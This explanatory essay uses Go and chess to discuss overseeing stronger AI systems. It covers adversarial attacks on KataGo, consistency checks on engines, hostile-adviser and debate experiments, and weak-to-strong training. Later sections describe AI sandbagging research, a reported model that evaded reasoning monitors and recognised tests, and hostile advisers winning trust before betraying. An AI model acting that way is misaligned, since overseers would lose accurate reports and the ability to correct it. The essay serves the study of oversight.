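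Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer scoring rule KataGo was using, a few hopeless stones that human players would remove were enough to cost it a large territory. Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, objected that people don't normally decide games this way and that KataGo would have won under realistic scoring. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the second adversary, which Wang and colleagues trained after blocking the passing trick.

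In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second adversary places a small group where KataGo will surround it, and KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
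|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than any person. Running ten million simulations would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

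The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can represent this circle, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats. KataGo's very high rating was accurate for the opponents it usually met but did not predict its losses to this one.

### What people added to the discovery

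Go players had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting this weakness. A machine found it, but people could then understand it from the game records. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on an online server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. The paper calls Pelrine a Go expert, but the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to repeat.

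People also applied the idea more widely than the adversary could. The adversary won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs, partly because it still chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies. Pelrine beat Leela Zero using the same idea, and other players used it against several more programs.

KataGo's developer suggested a cause in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the later research. Ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so the network gets too few examples, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over to them. KnightCap had a similar problem in chess, where its games against itself were too alike.

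### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to start 0.08 percent of the program's training games from positions with a ring of stones. The original adversary soon lost all 50 games in one test against a newer version. But after further training, the adversary used a slight variation of the same attack to win 47 percent of its games against that version running at 4,096 simulations per move.

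Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions, along with two others. For each one they trained new adversaries. All these results are for a defender using 65,536 simulations per move:

| Defence | Won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training from prepared ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of finding an attack and training against it | 42% |
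| A transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues think the weakness to ring attacks is more likely to come from training against a single opponent of identical strength and habits than from the use of a convolutional network. A convolutional network builds its judgment from small patches of the board, which might make a large ring hard to recognise, but the transformer has no such restriction and still lost to a ring attack.

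The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81 percent of its games against the program trained over the nine rounds when the program used 512 simulations, but only 4 percent when the program used 4,096. Over those rounds, the researchers also used 18 times as much computing to find attacks as to train the program against them. But the last attack still needed only about a quarter of the computing that had gone into the program it beat. Tseng and colleagues point out that the variations look much alike to people, who can easily teach a novice to defend against all of them.

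Players were still discussing the weakness in 2026. Ifeng's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports a livestream in which Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said that a person can beat top programs by playing chaotic moves as if they didn't know the game. He believed he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known this then. Nobody has tested that, and a livestream remark is much weaker evidence than a measured win rate.

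Shin's match against KataGo tested more conventional play. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that he lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) explains that in the second he chose a long opening sequence that settled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. It adds that when a program starts a fight or ignores a group in danger, human opponents assume it has already worked out the answer. That assumption is usually sensible, but an overseer who made it while KataGo ignored its endangered ring would have mistaken the error for a calculated decision.

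### Contradictions in chess engines

Nobody appears to have published a strategy that beats full-strength chess engines as regularly as the ring attack beats KataGo. Researchers may not have looked as hard, since training the ring adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days. But they have found individual evaluations by chess engines that must be wrong, using a method that doesn't require playing better than the engine.

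*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests a model by asking it related questions whose correct answers must be consistent with one another. A forecaster that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. Otherwise, at least one forecast is wrong, and people can tell before they know the results. In chess, swapping the two sides' positions shouldn't change the evaluation for the player to move, and playing a forced move shouldn't change the evaluation for either player. If there are no pawns and castling isn't possible, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the evaluation either.

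Fluri and colleagues applied these checks to Leela with 400 simulations per position, on a scale from −1 to +1:

| Change that should not affect the evaluation | Positions | Differ by more than 0.05 | Differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
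| Exchanging White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare, but 0.03 percent of 400,000 positions is still about 120. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68 percent and recommended a rook move. After that move, it estimated them at zero because White could force checkmate. Fluri and colleagues also found simple evaluation blunders in Stockfish. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced contradictions only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

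A chess novice can understand why two evaluations of the same position should match, and so can catch a superhuman engine's mistake when they don't. But the check doesn't show which evaluation is wrong, and it misses any mistake the engine makes consistently. KataGo would have failed the recommended-move check when its estimate collapsed just before it lost the ring of stones, but by then it was too late to save the game.

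### An adviser that may want the player to lose

KataGo was playing to win when it lost its ring. An overseer also has to consider that a system may be good at the task but aiming at something else. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed using chess to study this problem. The paper was concerned with a future "oracle", an AI much more intelligent than people that can only send and receive messages. People would have to decide whether to act on its answers without knowing its aims.

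In their proposal, a player receives advice from a program that is much stronger than both the player and the opponent. The program is either friendly and wants the player to win, or hostile and wants the player to lose. The player knows the probability of each but not which one is giving the advice. Training would work like this:

1. Four programs take part: the player, the opponent, a friendly adviser and a hostile one.
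2. Before each move, the player chooses a move without help.
3. The adviser then suggests one or more moves, possibly with reasons.
4. The player keeps the original move or switches to a suggested one, which shows whether the advice had any influence.

People could later replace the program as the player. One result to look for would be the lowest chance of being friendly at which an adviser is worth listening to. Miller and colleagues wrote that it would be bad news if players ignored every adviser with less than a 40 percent chance of being friendly, and better news if the threshold were 20 percent.

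A hostile adviser has to find moves that look good to a person but fail several moves later, because the player would stop listening if it suggested terrible ones. Finding such moves requires knowledge of how people judge positions. A friendly adviser also needs the player's trust, so when its best move looks strange, it may have to recommend a weaker one that the player will accept.

Good advice therefore doesn't prove that an adviser is friendly. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the player opens two doors, one after the other, and the adviser knows what is behind each. Suppose one door hides a prize of 10, another a prize of 2, and the rest nothing. If the adviser's first suggestion leads to the 10, the player can trust the second, because a hostile adviser would not give away 10 for the chance to withhold 2. Now add a trap that costs 100, but only if the player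 opens it second. A hostile adviser would gladly give away the 10 to be trusted about the next door, so the first suggestion no longer tells the player anything. (The values are invented.)

In chess, one well-timed bad suggestion can outweigh thirty good ones, so a run of good suggestions doesn't establish that an adviser is trying to help. Good behavior on small tasks is similarly ambiguous evidence about an AI system if its aims are unknown and a later task has much higher stakes.

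### What the advisees could detect

*Deception Chess* describes a game in which a few people tried this with human advisers. A player rated very roughly 850 had three advisers rated about 1550, one honest and two trying to make the player lose. The opponent was a chess program with an estimated rating of 1250, against which the player would normally expect to score about 9 percent.

The player won, but afterwards was 70 percent confident that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. This deceiver had given mostly good advice while planning a betrayal, which came too late because the opponent's position collapsed first. At one point the deceiver made up a warning that the player's queen might get trapped. The warning turned out to be correct, and the honest adviser had recommended the queen move that made the trap possible. Later the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a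 winning endgame, and everyone found the suggestion suspicious.

The player judged the moves and paid less attention to which advisers were honest. Comparing suggested moves was easier than thinking of good ones alone, even though two of the three advisers were hostile. But the skill gap was modest, and one game against a weak program is little evidence.

In a second game, a beginner had advisers rated around 1900. Short of time, the beginner captured a rook on a deceiver's advice, although the honest adviser insisted it was a horrible blunder. The capture allowed the opponent to take the beginner's queen, and the beginner soon lost. Afterwards the beginner was sure that the adviser who recommended the capture had been lying, and correctly named the other deceiver too, whereas the winner of the first game had not identified the honest adviser.

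*AI debate* tried the idea with written arguments. In one debate, three readers who gave a final answer, including one rated 2100, all chose the deceptive adviser's move, though the two moves were close in strength. In another, a reader rated around 1450 could question both advisers and ended up 75 percent confident in the deceptive one. The honest adviser's move would have left White about two pawns ahead, while the deceptive adviser's would have left White two pawns behind. The reader had never asked the honest adviser about the pawn capture that refuted the bad move, and said afterwards that the capture would have been impossible to find in a real game.

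These trials are far too small to estimate success rates, and the people playing the advisers had no superhuman ability to deceive. But the trials show why letting two advisers argue may not be enough. The honest adviser can expose a false claim only if the person asks about it, and must then explain the answer in terms the person can follow.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

People also influence a system's aims when they train it, and they may have to train it on tasks it does better than they do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small language model in place of the human teacher. In their chess experiment, they trained the small model to find the best first move in puzzles, had it label new puzzles, and trained a larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained a copy of the larger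 model on correct answers to see what it could do.

They measured the share of the gap that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher scored 40 percent, its student 52 percent and the copy trained on correct answers 80 percent, the student would have closed 12 of the 40 points between the teacher and the copy, or 30 percent of the gap.

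In chess, students of the smallest teachers recovered almost none of the gap between their teacher's performance and what they could have achieved with correct labels. When the teacher was close to the student in size, the share recovered could exceed 40 percent. With the same teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share, whereas on language tasks they generally recovered more. Training a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one, improved the results. All the models had seen chess games in pretraining, so the labels could draw out abilities they already had. A person training a future system would also depend on it already having the relevant abilities.

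Later work gives reasons for caution. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that a student model gains more from a teacher that knows different things, but that language models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed if the final system was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. Their estimate was about 52 percent in a debate game but only about 10 percent when the task was to find a flaw hidden in code.

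### Poor work that looks like a hard task

A chess engine that played below its strength would lose more games, and Fishtest, Stockfish's testing framework, can detect a drop of a few Elo points. Research has no comparable measure of performance, so if an AI system secretly put less effort into some of its research, the result could look like honest work on a hard problem.

Overseers could look for this by giving the system matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it completes 30 percent of the steps when the stated purpose is to make AI more capable, and 20 percent when it is to make AI safer. Someone who saw only the second figure could reasonably conclude that the tasks were hard. Comparing the two figures would show that the stated purpose affected the result when it shouldn't have, just as mirroring a chess position exposes a bad evaluation.

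Overseers would know from such a gap that the lower score did not reflect the system's full ability. The gap wouldn't show that the system wanted safety research to fail, since one of the descriptions might have been less clear.

Overseers can also use automatic monitors to read the reasoning a model writes while it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* warned that the Astra model could evade such monitors when instructed to. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the company's models. However, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported that Astra often recognised when it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that this made its own tests less informative. A hostile chess adviser would likewise give good advice in any game it knew was a test.

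### Who should stay in charge

Some argue that requiring a person's approval does more harm than good when a machine makes better decisions than people do and nobody has found a problem with its goal. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do the checking the policies require, and that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. The person overseeing an algorithm may also take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

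A correspondence player who copies every move from Stockfish is formally responsible for the game but contributes nothing to its quality. This is harmless in chess, but if an official approves benefit decisions in the same way, the people affected may wrongly believe that someone has considered their case.

The argument for keeping people in charge holds even if a machine makes better decisions. Those who live with a decision need someone they can question, vote out or take to court. A system with the wrong goal can't be relied on to correct it, however well it pursues that goal. People may also find it hard to take back authority once an institution has lost the staff and skills to work without the machine. On this view, a somewhat worse average result can be worth accepting, just as a country may prefer an elected government to a more competent one that nobody can remove.

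These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Green objects to authority that people hold only in name. They do conflict where effective control measurably worsens results, for instance if a doctor's final say over a better diagnostic system leads to more missed cancers. In such cases, it matters a great deal which decisions people keep. Approving every move takes much more effort than deciding whether to use the machine at all and within what limits, and it adds little when the machine plays better. The organisers of Shin's match limited KataGo to 20 seconds per move and stopped it from calculating during Shin's turns, although they could hardly have improved any of its moves.

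### What makes a check useful

An overseer needs evidence that doesn't come from the system's own judgment. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances was worthless while it was losing its ring, because the same network produced both the estimate and the mistake. A second program helps only if it fails in different ways. The transformer had a different design from KataGo but similar training, and it shared the weakness. Stockfish's network was trained on Leela's evaluations, so agreement between the two engines is weaker evidence than it looks. Mirrored positions, matched tasks and an adversary trained to win provide more independent evidence, because none of them requires the system's judgment to be correct.

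Human overseers also need the evidence early enough to act on it. An alarm triggered by the collapse in KataGo's estimate would often have left only one move, too few to save the ring. The beginner in the second deception game received the right warning but didn't have enough time to weigh it.

Finally, the overseer must have the power to stop the system. Pausing a decision is often safer than replacing it, because a false alarm then causes only a delay. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 10 of them seriously wrong, and a reviewer pauses 6 of those 10 along with 100 good ones. If a serious error does as much harm as 100 pauses, the reviewer prevents the harm of 600 pauses by making 106. Replacing the 100 good decisions with the reviewer's own could do far more harm than pausing them. The calculation changes in an emergency, when a delay may itself be a serious error.

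The reviewer also has to be free to use this power. If an employer counts every pause against the reviewer's productivity and never counts a missed error, the reviewer will rarely pause, and approval will again mean very little.
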